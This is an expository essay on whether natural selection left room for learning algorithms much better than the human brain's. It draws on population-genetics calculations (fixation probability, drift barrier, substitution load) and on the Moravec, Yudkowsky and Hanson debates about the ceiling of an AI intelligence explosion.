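# Natural selection as a weak and constrained optimizer of learning algorithms

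## The claim about evolution and the biology behind it

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits spread when the organisms that carry them leave more surviving offspring than others do. Over hundreds of millions of years, it produced nervous systems that learn, including the human brain. A brain's learning algorithm, or learning rule, is the procedure by which it changes itself in response to experience, as distinct from what it has already learned. Engineers also write learning algorithms for machines, so we can ask how the human brain's algorithm compares with the best one that anyone could build.

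People who forecast AI progress often argue that the brain's learning algorithm is probably far from the best possible, because natural selection is a weak optimizer. An optimizer here is any process that pushes designs towards higher scores on some measure, with or without foresight. On this view, selection is slow, proceeds by small local steps and cannot scrap a design and start afresh. It also favoured designs that left more surviving offspring, which has little to do with research. Much better learning algorithms should therefore exist, in which case AI software could improve well past the human level before progress runs out. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) make this argument in a few lines of *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, which they label a rough research note, and give "evolution is a blind search process" as one of several reasons. *Preparing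 for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise puts the upper bound on algorithmic efficiency far beyond the human brain. The opposing case is that selection searched on an enormous scale, acted directly on how well animals learn, and produced similar brains in distant lineages.

How much better a learning algorithm could be than the human brain's matters because AI systems already do part of the research that improves AI, and this feedback loop could make progress accelerate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, simulated the loop with computing hardware and the number of human researchers held fixed, and progress kept accelerating on its own in 49% of the simulations. That model has no ceiling, so it bears on whether progress accelerates but not on where it stops. The model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson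 and Houlden, 2025) includes a ceiling. Each doubling of software quality reduces the returns to further research by a fixed amount, and progress slows once returns fall below a certain level and ends at the ceiling. Acceleration stops at about the time AI catches up with people if the ceiling is just above the human brain, but may continue long afterwards if it is far above. The result therefore depends heavily on the height of the ceiling, and Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their estimate of it involves a fair amount of guesswork. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that progress could also stall well short of any such ceiling because of limitations in the AI that starts the process.

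### Selection as an optimizer

Natural selection requires individuals that differ, offspring that resemble their parents, and some variants that leave more offspring than others. The ability to digest milk is an example. Most people, like other mammals, lose the ability to digest milk sugar after infancy because their bodies make less of an enzyme called lactase. Some people keep making it. Among Europeans, the usual cause is a single DNA letter near the lactase gene, a T where most people have a C. These two versions of the site are called alleles. Everyone has two copies of the site, and a parent with one T passes it to each child with probability one half. If adults who can digest milk raise slightly more children, T becomes more common in the next generation.

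Fitness is the expected number of surviving offspring, relative to the rest of the population. Because it is an expectation, an individual's bad luck doesn't change it, and a carrier of T who drowns at the age of six had the same fitness as any other carrier. The selection coefficient, s, is an allele's proportional fitness advantage. If each copy of T brought 1% more offspring, s would be 0.01. If T also made up 10% of the copies of the gene in a population, selection would raise its share to about 10.09% in one generation.

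Chance also changes T's frequency, often by more than selection does. Genetic drift is random change in allele frequencies from one generation to the next. Its strength depends on the effective population size, Ne, which is the size of an idealized population that would show the same amount of drift as the real one. Ne is usually well below the actual population size, because a few individuals leave many descendants and hard times leave few survivors. With an Ne of 1,000, drift would typically shift T's frequency by about 0.7 percentage points in a generation, some seven times the change from selection. With an Ne of a million, the typical random shift would be 0.02 points, and selection would have the larger effect. Even in the small population, an allele with a 1% advantage that has already reached 10% would still usually spread to everyone, because selection pushes in the same direction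 every generation and drift does not.

A new mutation is much more likely to be lost, because it exists in only one copy. In a stable population, its carrier has two surviving children on average, each with an even chance of inheriting it. If family sizes vary at random, the chance that no child inherits it is about 37% for a neutral allele and 36% for one with a 1% advantage. Most helpful mutations are lost this way within a few generations. Those that survive may reach fixation, the point at which every member of the population carries the allele.

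The milk allele has not spread that far. *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* estimates that selection on the European version was strong until about 100 generations ago and then weakened. *Unlocking Ethiopia's genomic landscape and its global significance* reports that nearly 35% of people worldwide digest milk as adults, some because of other mutations. The same review notes that the European allele became common only in the last few millennia, and that its rise does not closely match the history of dairying. Geneticists can be more confident that selection acted on the allele than about why it did.

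Biologists often picture this as a climb on a fitness landscape, a map from possible genotypes to fitness, with single mutations as the steps. Going from C to T was one step uphill, about the easiest kind of improvement. Many conceivable improvements are harder. If a better design is several mutations away, and each of them is harmful without the others, a population tends to stay at its local optimum, a design that no single small change improves. The landscape also changes over time. T was useful only where there was milk to drink, and whatever made it so valuable in Europe seems to have faded.

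### What the genome specifies and what a lifetime adds

Selection can improve a learning algorithm only through genes that affect it, and the genome holds limited information. Davidson and Houlden estimate that it contains about a billion bits, while the brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Even at one bit per synapse, a list of connection strengths would be 100,000 times too long to fit. So the genome has to work more like a recipe, specifying types of nerve cell, rules for how growing fibres find their targets, and rules for how a synapse strengthens or weakens with the activity around it. It also supplies motivations, such as hunger, pain and curiosity, which determine what counts as a good outcome for the learner. The learner has to get words, faces, the way home and the rules of arithmetic from experience.

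*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* uses a comparison to software to distinguish evolution from learning within a lifetime. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the breadth of human ability.) The genome corresponds to the code that engineers write for, say, an AI that plays Pac-Man, and natural selection corresponds to the engineers. A lifetime's learning corresponds to the training run, and the adult's thoughts and actions correspond to those of the trained player. Training one AI model is therefore on a different level from the whole of evolution, and a childhood is a closer match. The essay also describes one part of the brain, centred on the neocortex, as running a general learning algorithm, while another part calculates the rewards that steer it. This description is simplified and contestable, but the larger point doesn't depend on it.

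Selection optimizes a learning algorithm by acting on genetic differences in how animals learn. For example, a mutation might alter a receptor protein and so change how much a synapse strengthens after a burst of activity. Animals with the mutation then learn slightly faster or slower where food is and which neighbours to avoid. If that changes how many of their offspring survive, the allele's frequency changes too. What each animal learned is lost when it dies, except for what others learned by watching it or being taught by it.

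Selection acts on whole animals, so a better learning rule may be lost if it happens to come with weaker immunity. Selection also acts on the learning rule together with the brain's starting wiring and the animal's motivations. An animal that seems to learn fast may have had less to learn because it inherited part of the answer. This could explain some of what looks like an excellent learning algorithm in a human child.

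### Three ways of being "not optimal"

A learning algorithm can fall short in different senses, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

An evolved system may be worse than physics allows even if selection optimized it well. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, cite a theoretical design for an artificial red blood cell that would let a person go 3.8 hours between breaths. This does not show that selection did a bad job on red blood cells, because the design needs materials and pressures that evolution never had to work with. Several of the reasons Davidson and Houlden give for expecting room for improvement also concern limits on what selection had to work with. Signals in the brain travel slowly. Brains cannot do weight sharing, the use of one set of stored numbers in different parts of a network, which today's language models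 depend on. And a synapse changes according to conditions nearby, whereas a machine can work out how every connection in a network should change to reduce an error. These limits would remain even if selection were the best optimizer imaginable.

Another possibility is that neurons could run a better learning rule on the same energy and in the same skull, and that selection missed it. This is the possibility that depends on selection being weak. Davidson and Houlden illustrate it with a nerve in the giraffe that runs down the neck and back up, ending close to where it started. The detour is easy to recognise as waste because anyone can see the shorter route. Nobody can yet identify a better learning rule for the brain, because nobody fully knows the rule it uses.

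Finally, an evolved learning rule may be good for a purpose other than ours. It could be the best that cells can implement for raising children on a savannah and still be mediocre for proving theorems. Bostrom and colleagues remark that there has been little selection specifically for formal mathematics or literacy, as opposed to the general learning abilities that people also apply to them. But to the extent that research depends on general learning, evolution selected for research ability too, so the lack of specific selection matters less.

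The comparison that matters for AI is slightly different from all of these, because AI has to run on actual chips. Chips avoid the brain's slow signals and local updates but have their own constraints, such as on memory access. The brain's hardware and algorithm also evolved together, and Davidson and Houlden concede that improvements in software alone cannot copy this advantage. Ord makes the related point that even an optimal neural network might fall far below the best intelligence that the same computing power could support. Davidson and Houlden's estimate of four to ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of headroom beyond human learning combines gains of all these kinds with gains from better training data, so it does not measure how weakly selection optimized.

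### The evolutionary optimality challenge

Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) offer a scheme for sorting such cases in *The Wisdom of Nature*, a chapter on the ethics of human enhancement that the 2021 chapter builds on. They ask when we should expect a drug or a genetic change to improve on a healthy human body. They start out suspicious, because bodies are complicated and poorly understood, and even attempts at repair often go wrong. So for any proposed improvement, they ask why humans have not already evolved it. They call this question the evolutionary optimality challenge and allow three kinds of answer.

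The trade-offs that shaped a trait may have changed since it evolved. A craving for fat and sugar and a body that stores the surplus help people survive where food is scarce and unreliable, but they lead to obesity and diabetes where high-calorie food is always available. A weaker appetite would help many people now, but we would not expect evolution to have produced one, because it would have been dangerous for most of human history.

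People may want things that natural selection does not favor. Many want sex without conception, for example, and contraceptives provide it. Natural selection would be very unlikely to produce an easy way to turn off reproduction, so the lack of one is no evidence of how hard it is to make.

An improvement may also be beyond evolution's reach. Biology cannot build some things, such as silicon chips. Other improvements, such as adult milk digestion, have not had time to spread. Evolution can also get stuck short of an improvement, and the sickle-cell allele is an unusual example. One copy protects against malaria, but two cause a potentially fatal anaemia. The ideal population would consist entirely of people with one copy, but selection cannot maintain it, because a child of two such people has a one in four chance of inheriting two copies and the same chance of inheriting none. Genetic screening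 could ensure that every child has one copy.

These answers are easy to give without enough support. Someone who appeals to different values should be able to say where the improvement would reduce fitness. If no plausible reduction comes to mind, Bostrom and Sandberg take that as a warning that nobody has understood some important effect. This makes the appeal hard to defend for learning, since an animal that learned more from less experience would seem to benefit. An appeal to what biology cannot build has a similar weakness, because evolution might have achieved the same effect by other means. Someone who points out that neurons cannot share weights would also have to show that brains do not get much the same benefit in another way. Eye movements, for example, may provide part of that benefit, because they bring objects from anywhere in view onto the same small patch of retina.

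Adjusting a design is also different from producing one. Bostrom and Sandberg compare the enhancer to a mediocre technician who could never design a car but might well turn a BMW into a crude rain collector. The technician starts with a BMW, whereas AI developers have no working brain to adjust and must come up with a learning algorithm themselves. A good answer to the challenge therefore removes one reason to doubt that a better algorithm exists, but it doesn't show that anyone can find it. Bostrom and colleagues address that second question only in a footnote, where they say that outdoing evolution becomes a more reasonable assumption as technology advances.

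## How the argument entered the debate on an intelligence explosion

AI researchers were reasoning from the limits of evolution decades before Bostrom and Sandberg set out their challenge. One of the earliest was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who pointed out in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976) that the time needed to find the best arrangement of parts usually grows exponentially with the number of parts. Designers can avoid this by building small assemblies and then combining them. Evolution did much the same, going from atoms to amino acids, proteins, cells, organs and animals. But a result built this way is probably larger and less efficient than the best possible one.

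Moravec concludes that engineers should soon be able to build intelligence, because evolution produced it several times under these constraints. He also concludes that physics presumably allows something that could do everything a person does while being vastly smaller and more efficient, which evolution has not had the time or space to produce.

Participants in the later debate often conflated these conclusions. The existence of human beings is evidence that engineers can match what evolution produced, but it is no evidence of how far a learning algorithm could surpass the human brain's. Moravec's comparison with flight illustrates the difference. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but people learned that a machine could fly faster than all of them only by building aircraft.

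Moravec argued that evolution had left room for improvement mainly because it had been short of time. But he also observed that where biologists had tentative wiring diagrams of nervous systems, the neurons formed efficient, clever assemblies, which counts against his argument. He found this efficiency unsurprising, because unnecessary neurons use energy.

Moravec thought AI mainly lacked computing power, by a factor of about a million. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, disagreed in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would be adequate even with a billion times the power. In his opinion, which he offered only as that, existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough. If McCarthy was right about existing computers and Moravec was right about the factor of a million,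 a human-level program could run on about a millionth of the brain's computing power, which would leave enormous room to improve on the efficiency of the brain's algorithms.

Not all early writers treated evolution as uniformly slow. Moravec listed sex and individual death among the ways it had sped up. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made this acceleration central to his account. He argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that evolution speeds up because the more capable methods from one stage help to create the next.

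The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a fuller account of evolution as a designer in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), describing it as trial and error with no intelligence. Mutations are random edits at the lowest level of the design, the test is whether the whole organism reproduces, and nothing anticipates how conditions may change. Unlike a human designer, evolution cannot plan several changes that are useful only together. It also "never refactors its code", meaning that it does not reorganise a working design.

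Yudkowsky thought that evolution had probably put more design effort into the brain's simpler levels than a programming team could, and he expected the brain's deficits to lie in its higher organisation and in how well older parts serve deliberate reasoning. This weakens the case for a much better learning rule, because the rules by which synapses change are old and low-level, and he expected evolution to have done well there. A much better rule would probably have to be of a different kind, one that evolution could not reach through small improvements.

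Yudkowsky also had an argument that intelligence could exceed the human level that doesn't depend on evolution being weak. He argued that humans were the first species intelligent enough for rapid cultural growth, so it would be an astonishing coincidence if the limits of intelligence lay exactly at our level. This is persuasive about intelligence as a whole but less so about the learning algorithm, which may be much older than our species. If the algorithm reached its limit in some early mammal, and humans became capable of rapid cultural growth by running it on a larger brain, there would be no coincidence to explain.

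### The "blind idiot God"

The best-known description of evolution in this debate comes from Yudkowsky's (2007) blog post *An Alien God*, which likens evolution to Azathoth, the "blind idiot God" of H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. Yudkowsky was correcting a habit of using the word "evolution" to explain anything in nature that looks useful. A gene for a better rattlesnake rattle spreads only if the rattle leads to more copies of that gene. But people who know that nobody designed animals may still reason as if an "Evolution Fairy" promoted whichever genes seemed helpful, and might suppose, for example, that rattlesnakes have rattles for the benefit of passers-by.

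Yudkowsky gives other examples of the same point. Old elephants starve when their last teeth fall out. A painless death would not change how many offspring they leave, so selection does not favour it. A human engineer might have made lettuce taste delicious to anyone short of vitamins, but selection left people craving fat and sugar. The human retina has its light-sensitive cells behind its nerves, which causes a blind spot. Turning it round would take many simultaneous changes, and an animal with only some of them would be blind.

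"Blind" here means without foresight and "idiot" means without a mind, so neither word describes the quality of the results. The same post places evolution closer to a god than to random noise, because a small but consistent link between genes and reproduction adds up over millions of years. In the elephant and lettuce examples, selection favoured something other than what people would like. Only the retina example shows selection missing a design that would have been better for reproduction, and the human eye still sees very well. The post therefore gives little reason to think that the brain's learning algorithm is poor.

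### The 2008 exchange with Hanson

Yudkowsky applied this picture to AI the following year in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* (2008). He had come to regard both natural selection and human intelligence as optimizers, and he compared their speeds. Selection needs hundreds of generations to do anything and millions of years to produce a complex new design, whereas a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. He found it remarkable that selection works at all, since it began by accident and nothing had optimized it.

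Yudkowsky's main argument rests on the distinction between what an optimizer produces and how it works. Selection constantly changes animals, but the animals' genes rarely change how selection works. The exceptions, such as cells and sex, were so important that biologists organise the history of life around them. Science has likewise changed what people know without changing the brain. An AI able to rewrite its own code would be the first optimizer with no fixed part, so he expected its progress to look completely different from anything in Earth's history. He described this as reasoning by analogy, good for qualitative predictions at best.

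The economist Robin Hanson called the theory "meta-level determinism" and checked it against history in *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism* (Hanson, 2008). He took it to predict that growth accelerated most when natural selection and human culture began, and next most with cells, sex, writing and science. Of five dramatic events in the fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first animals 0.6 billion years ago, perhaps two fit the prediction. He acknowledged that the record is too poor to expect a close match.

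Hanson was more confident about recent history. The arrival of humans, farming and industry seem to have raised growth rates by similar proportions, although Yudkowsky's theory implies that the arrival of humans should stand out. Writing appeared at about the same time as farming but can hardly have caused it, because few people could write and what they wrote did not help farmers much. Hanson thought that farming came from a slow accumulation of skill with plants and animals, and industry from networks of specialists. He granted that improvements to the process of improvement are probably more powerful, other things being equal, but thought that an AI that could change its own design might lack the wisdom to do it well.

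In November 2008 Hanson developed the point about accumulation in "Friendly Teams", a post in Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). His example was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computer tools could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in 1968, but it lost most of its funding a few years later and never became radically productive. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped the team much, because good tools depend on thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky replied that human brains had taken over, while Engelbart had not, because the brains' advantages compounded more strongly. Hanson did not see why an AI's advantages would compound more than those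 of a team of people with tools.

Hanson's objections concern how much difference a better learning algorithm would make. They do not dispute that evolution lacks foresight, and they allow for an algorithm much better than the brain's. If ability is mostly a store of small insights, a better learner would still have to acquire them, though it would do so faster if it got more out of each experience. Yudkowsky's remark that nobody would get far by telling chimpanzees to test their ideas by experiment is a fair reply to anyone who credits everything to culture. It is evidence that culture needs a good enough brain, but not that a better brain than ours would get much more out of culture.

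### Whether returns to selection were falling

A common objection to runaway self-improvement is that each gain in intelligence might take exponentially more work than the last. Yudkowsky replied in 2008 that no such increase had occurred during the evolution of humans, and he gave the full argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). If selection was still improving cognition as easily as ever when modern humans appeared, it had probably not come close to the best design, which would leave headroom above human intelligence.

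Yudkowsky counts about 3.2 million years from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, to *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million from there to *Homo sapiens*. If returns had fallen sharply, the later interval should have been far longer or brought far less improvement. The dates alone aren't enough to test this, since the named fossils do not mark equal steps in intelligence. So he also considers throat shapes (a clue to speech), tools, campfires and brain sizes, and thinks they look like steady or slightly accelerating progress.

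Yudkowsky admits to "waving my hands" here, and the evidence is weak. Nobody knows how intelligent the makers of a campfire had to be. Anthropologists can estimate brain size from skulls, but not how good the brain's learning algorithm was. Yudkowsky stresses that human brains look like scaled-up chimpanzee brains, so much of the gain in intelligence may have come from running an old learning algorithm on more neurons. In that case, progress could have stayed steady long after the algorithm stopped improving, at least until the difficulty of childbirth and the brain's energy needs limited its size.

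He also argues that if each advance had been much harder to evolve than the one before, other species should have had time to catch up. Chimpanzees, for instance, could have acquired a simple language without grammar during the long time hominids took to evolve grammar. Instead, humans are far ahead of every other species in intelligence, whereas no species is far ahead of all others in being poisonous. But this argument assumes that chimpanzees faced similar selection for intelligence, and Yudkowsky thinks it very likely that hominids faced much more. Humans also had close competitors until Neanderthals died out about 40,000 years ago, but Neanderthals shared most of our ancestry, so they are a poor test of whether a separate lineage could catch up.

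Another problem is that if selection for hominid intelligence became a thousand times stronger after *Homo erectus*, returns per unit of selection could have collapsed without any slowdown in the fossil record. Yudkowsky replies that chance eliminates most mutations with small advantages, so evolution would nearly have stopped if the benefit of each new mutation had dwindled to almost nothing.

This limits how small the benefit to fitness can be, but a small gain in intelligence can bring a large gain in fitness. Yudkowsky gives the example of people competing to mate with whoever seems even slightly smarter than the rest. His reply also leaves out how often helpful mutations arise. Returns would also fall if the mutations that spread became steadily rarer, even if each remained as valuable as before.

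Strong selection also makes it puzzling that humans did not evolve mostly new brain structures. Yudkowsky explains this by arguing that interdependent changes have to spread one after another. If allele B helps only animals with allele A, and allele C helps only those with both, selection barely favors B until A is common, and barely favors C until both A and B are. Reproduction shuffles genes every generation, so a rare individual with all three would seldom pass on the full set. Stronger selection makes each allele spread faster and lets more unrelated improvements spread at once, but it still barely favors B until A is common. Only a few hundred thousand generations separate humans from their common ancestor with chimpanzees, too few for an elaborate new organ to evolve.

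This explanation has a firmer basis than the reading of the fossils, since it follows from how inheritance works. It gives a reason to expect that there are good designs selection has not had time to reach. But it also weakens the argument about returns, because if the brain's basic design hardly changed over this period, we can learn little from the period about how much a better design would have helped.

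### Difficulty for evolution and difficulty for engineers

Yudkowsky also thinks it unlikely that something easy for natural selection would be hard for engineers, and gives the freely rotating wheel as an example of the reverse. A few molecular machines in cells contain one, and it works very efficiently, but animals have no wheels because a partly evolved wheel is of little use. Engineers can picture the finished wheel and build it. He infers from such cases that improving intelligence should be easier for engineers than for selection at every stage, although selection has a long head start.

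Yudkowsky tests this on an imagined history in which engineers take eighty years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*. He would be astonished by such a history. Humans share most of their brain architecture with chimpanzees, so a team that had built nearly all of it should not take so long to build the rest. The history is still possible, since the early stages might be much easier for engineers than for evolution and the later ones only slightly easier.

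The general rule is less secure than the example. Yudkowsky concedes in a footnote that engineers had not yet built a fully self-replicating machine, which evolution did billions of years ago. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) examine the step from evolution to engineers more carefully. Their version of the argument is that evolution produced human intelligence, so producing it was not hard for evolution, and that it is therefore not extremely difficult for engineers, who will probably do it before long. They point out that the step to engineers needs support from outside the argument, such as evidence that AI researchers are good at finding new methods, and anyone confident enough in the researchers wouldn't need the evolutionary argument.

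The previous step in the argument also has a problem, because observers will find that intelligence evolved on their planet however unlikely that was. Yudkowsky replies that the time from mouse-like ancestors to humans was probably too short to include an extremely unlikely evolutionary change. He adds that even a change that almost never evolves might be easy for an engineer to make.

All of this concerns feasibility, which is a less pressing question now that AI systems do some AI research themselves. The weakness of evolution also supports headroom, but the two arguments conflict to some extent. The argument for feasibility is that workable designs are probably easy to find, since even a poor search found intelligence, while the argument for headroom is that a poor search must have missed a great deal. But if intelligence was easy to find because small improvements lead smoothly up to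 it, the same small improvements may have carried the brain's learning algorithm close to the best possible. If better algorithms instead lie across gaps that small steps cannot cross, evolution would have missed them, but its success with the brain is then no reason to expect engineers to find them easily.

The two views are compatible. Selection might still have been improving the learning algorithm when humans appeared, though fossils are poor evidence of that. Or engineers might be able to reach designs that selection could not, as they did with the wheel. The second defence is more promising, but people already had wheels when they asked why animals lack them, and to make the same case about learning, someone would first have to identify an algorithm better than the brain's.

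## How fast selection improves a design

Whether selection had time to perfect the brain's learning rule depends partly on how quickly helpful mutations spread, which population geneticists can calculate. Yudkowsky (2007) applied two of their standard formulas in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, an essay arguing against giving evolution more credit than biology supports.

### Chance and time for a single mutation

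A new beneficial mutation with a selection coefficient of s has a chance of about 2s of reaching fixation. One that brings 3% more offspring, which is a lot for a mutation, therefore spreads to the whole population about 6% of the time and otherwise dies out. This chance doesn't depend on population size because the mutation is most likely to die out while it has only a few carriers, and their luck doesn't depend on how many other individuals there are.

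The blog post *couple of notes on fixation prob. of beneficial allele* (2013) explains that 2s is exact only for an infinite population in which family sizes vary no more than they would by chance. In real populations, a few parents often leave far more offspring than the rest for reasons unrelated to the mutation. The biologist Michael Lynch accounts for this in his chapter *Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process* (2022) by multiplying 2s by Ne/N, the ratio of the effective to the actual population size. If a population of a million had an Ne of 10,000, a mutation with a 1% advantage would reach fixation 0.02% of the time instead of 2%. Yudkowsky's 6% is therefore close to a best case, although *Rates of Evolution* notes that the odds improve while a population is growing.

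A mutation that does spread takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where ln(N) is the natural logarithm of the population size. While it is rare, its carriers multiply by 1 + s each generation, so the mutation takes about ln(N)/s generations to go from one copy to half the population. The old version then takes about as long to disappear, because its last carriers dwindle at the same slow rate. An advantage of 3% takes about 768 generations to spread through 100,000 individuals and 875 to spread through 500,000. An advantage of 1% takes about 2,763 generations, or roughly 70,000 years at 25 years a generation, to spread through a million individuals, Yudkowsky's figure for the human population in hunter-gatherer times. These are averages, and Charlesworth (2019), in *How long does it take to fix a favorable mutation*, calculates that actual times can vary a good deal even in very large populations.

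The right mutation can take longer to arise than to spread. Yudkowsky assumes one copying error per 100 million DNA letters per generation, so a particular error turns up about once every 100 generations in a population of a million. If it brings a 1% advantage and has a 2% chance of spreading through the population, the average wait for a copy that spreads is 5,000 generations. With an Ne of only 10,000, the wait is 500,000 generations. Counting both copies of the gene that each person carries halves this to 250,000, which is about the time since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. These figures are for a change to one particular letter, and the wait is much shorter if many different mutations would work or if the population already contains one of them.

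An improvement in one species also doesn't spread to others. If crows evolved a better learning rule, primates would still have to evolve it separately.

### The drift barrier

Both formulas assume that the advantage is large enough to outweigh drift. In a talk called *The Population-genetic Environment*, Lynch (2012) puts the smallest such advantage at about 1/(2Ne), or 0.005% for an Ne of 10,000, which is roughly what geneticists infer for ancestral humans. As a design improves, the remaining improvements tend to get smaller, and refinement stops at about the point where they become too small to outweigh drift. Lynch calls this point the drift barrier.

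Lynch used the idea to explain why mutation rates are not lower. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so selection favours more accurate copying of DNA, but each further gain in accuracy prevents less harm than the one before. Species with a larger Ne should therefore copy their DNA more accurately. *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features* reports that they do, with mutation rates roughly inversely proportional to Ne across a thousandfold range of Ne. The evidence is weaker among mammals, whose effective population sizes vary much less. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* casts doubt on whether the barrier explains the differences among them.

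The barrier is gradual. According to the full formula for the chance of fixation, a mutation worth 0.005% in a population of 10,000 reaches fixation about 2.3 times as often as one with no effect. If mutations in both directions were equally common, the population would have the better version of such a site about 88% of the time in the long run. For a site worth a tenth as much, the figure would be about 55%, close to the 50% expected without selection. But mutations damage a working part more often than they improve it. If harmful changes were ten times as common as the changes that reverse them, the two figures would fall to about 42% and 11%.

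Lynch and Menor (2025) simulated traits that depend on many DNA sites in *The divergence of mean phenotypes under persistent Gaussian selection*. Population size made an especially large difference when a trait's ideal value was at or beyond the limit of what mutations could produce. Learning may well be such a trait, if animals would always benefit from learning more from each experience.

### Changes to a learning rule that are too small to matter

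Suppose an allele slightly improves how much synapses strengthen. If carriers average two surviving children each, an advantage of 0.005% means one extra surviving child for every 10,000 carriers. How much better they would have to learn to gain that advantage depends on how much learning affects the number of offspring. If animals that learned 10% faster left 1% more offspring, a figure invented for illustration, an allele would have to speed up learning by 0.05% to reach the barrier.

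Many changes may fall below it. Lynch's chapter cites estimates that between 10% and 50% of mutations in multicellular species reduce fitness by less than 0.001%. Lynch also warns that these figures describe mutations in general and have no known connection to particular traits.

Suppose that 1,000 sites affect the learning rule and that each copy of the better version at a site increases offspring by 0.0005%. If mutations were equally common in both directions, about 450 sites would have the worse version. Together, these would reduce offspring by less than half a percent and learning speed by about 5% at the invented exchange rate. If harmful mutations were ten times as common as helpful ones, about 890 sites would have the worse version, and learning speed would be about 9% lower. Selection could therefore miss hundreds of improvements that together would make the learning rule only slightly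 better.

The drift barrier could prevent a much larger improvement if there were far more such sites, or if better learning hardly affected the number of offspring. Enzymes may offer a parallel to the second case. *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features* reports that enzymes outside a cell's central metabolism are on average about 30 times less efficient than those within it, which suggests that selection on them is weaker. Some kinds of learning may likewise have had little effect on how many offspring our ancestors had. This is less plausible for learning in general, since animals use it to find food and avoid enemies.

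### Limits on many improvements at once

The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane pointed out another limit in 1957. For one allele to replace another, individuals without it must die or have fewer offspring, and a population can sustain only so many of these "selective deaths" in each generation. *Substitution load revisited* (Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel, 2025) reviews the argument. Haldane estimated that the total for one allele is 20 to 30 times the population size. This total hardly depends on the strength of selection, because a weaker advantage causes fewer selective deaths per generation but takes proportionately more generations to spread. Haldane assumed that selection could account for at most about 10% of deaths in the long run, and concluded that a species could fix one allele every 300 generations. At that rate, 300,000 generations would allow 1,000 changes to the entire body,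 including its defences against disease.

Later work suggests that selection can be much faster. Haldane compared the average individual with one that had every helpful allele then spreading, but such an individual is unlikely to exist. Warren Ewens instead used the best individual likely to exist, and got a limit of about one allele every 20 generations if each gives a 1% advantage. A population still cannot lose more offspring than it can spare, and if selection causes 10% of deaths, as Haldane assumed, this alone would limit it to one allele every 97 generations. Matheson and colleagues checked the 10% against data on 517 genotypes of a small plant, *Arabidopsis thaliana*, in eight sets of growing conditions. Selection accounted for between 8.5% and 95% of deaths. These plants did not grow in natural conditions, and women have far fewer children than plants have seeds, so the limit may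 be tighter for humans. But Haldane's limit of one allele every 300 generations is no longer a good reason to think that selection was too slow.

Selection also has to make up for a constant inflow of harmful mutations. Matheson, Hernández and colleagues (2025) put the number at 2 to 10 per newborn in *Human deleterious mutation rate slows adaptation and implies high fitness variance*. In one of their simulations, a population of 20,000 fixed 56,255 harmful mutations and 6,387 helpful ones over 200,000 generations. On average, each harmful mutation reduced fitness by about 0.004% and each helpful one raised it by about 0.4%, so the helpful ones made up for the damage. Across their simulations, harmful mutations slowed adaptation to the environment by about 13% at two per person and about 55% at ten.

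Helpful mutations can also slow one another's spread. Two that arise on the same chromosome in different individuals compete until recombination, the exchange of DNA between a parent's paired chromosomes, puts them together. Stephan (2025) calculates in *Fixation Time for Competing Beneficial Mutations and Their Genomic Footprint* that a chromosome carrying both can then spread through the whole population. For fruit flies, he estimates that while one helpful mutation spreads, about 20 others that will also succeed could arise on the same chromosome, and about seven of them may interfere with it. Sexual populations therefore make many improvements at the same time, so multiplying Yudkowsky's 768 generations by the number of improvements an animal needs would overestimate the time required.

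When each change depends on the one before, multiplying the time for one change by the number of changes gives a better estimate. In Yudkowsky's example, allele B gives a 5% advantage, but only to animals with allele A. B's chance of fixation is 0.1% while A is at a frequency of 1%, and 10% once every animal has A. If a mechanism has ten such parts, each giving a 1% advantage once the earlier ones are in place, they would take about 28,000 generations to spread one after another in a population of a million. If each mutation also takes an average of 5,000 generations to appear, the total is about 78,000 generations, or nearly two million years for humans. The real figure could be somewhat lower, because each part begins to help before the previous one is universal, or far higher if the effective population size is small.

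### Selection on existing differences

Most of these calculations start from a single new mutation, but selection can often act on standing variation, the many DNA differences that already exist among members of a population. An allele with a 1% advantage that is already at a frequency of 10% is no longer at risk of early loss, and takes only about 440 generations to reach 90%. Selection can also change the frequencies of thousands of alleles at the same time.

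Animal and plant breeders can predict the result of selection without knowing any of the genes, using the breeder's equation, R = h²S. R is the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next. The heritability, h², is the share of the trait's variation that comes from genetic differences whose effects add up, which offspring inherit predictably. S is the trait's average among the individuals that become parents minus its average in the whole population. (It is not the selection coefficient, s.)

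In an imaginary species of bird that hides seeds for the winter, the average bird remembers 100 hiding places, with a standard deviation of 20 and a heritability of 0.3. Birds that remember more are more likely to survive, so those that live to breed average 110. The selection differential S is then 10, the response R is 0.3 × 10 = 3, and the next generation averages 103. If selection and heritability stay the same, the average reaches 130 after ten generations, which only about 7% of the original birds could match.

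This requires only small changes in allele frequencies. If 1,000 sites contributed equally to the inherited differences, and the better allele at each began at 50%, ten generations of selection would raise those alleles to only about 53%. None would be close to fixation, so the population could keep improving for a long time without new mutations.

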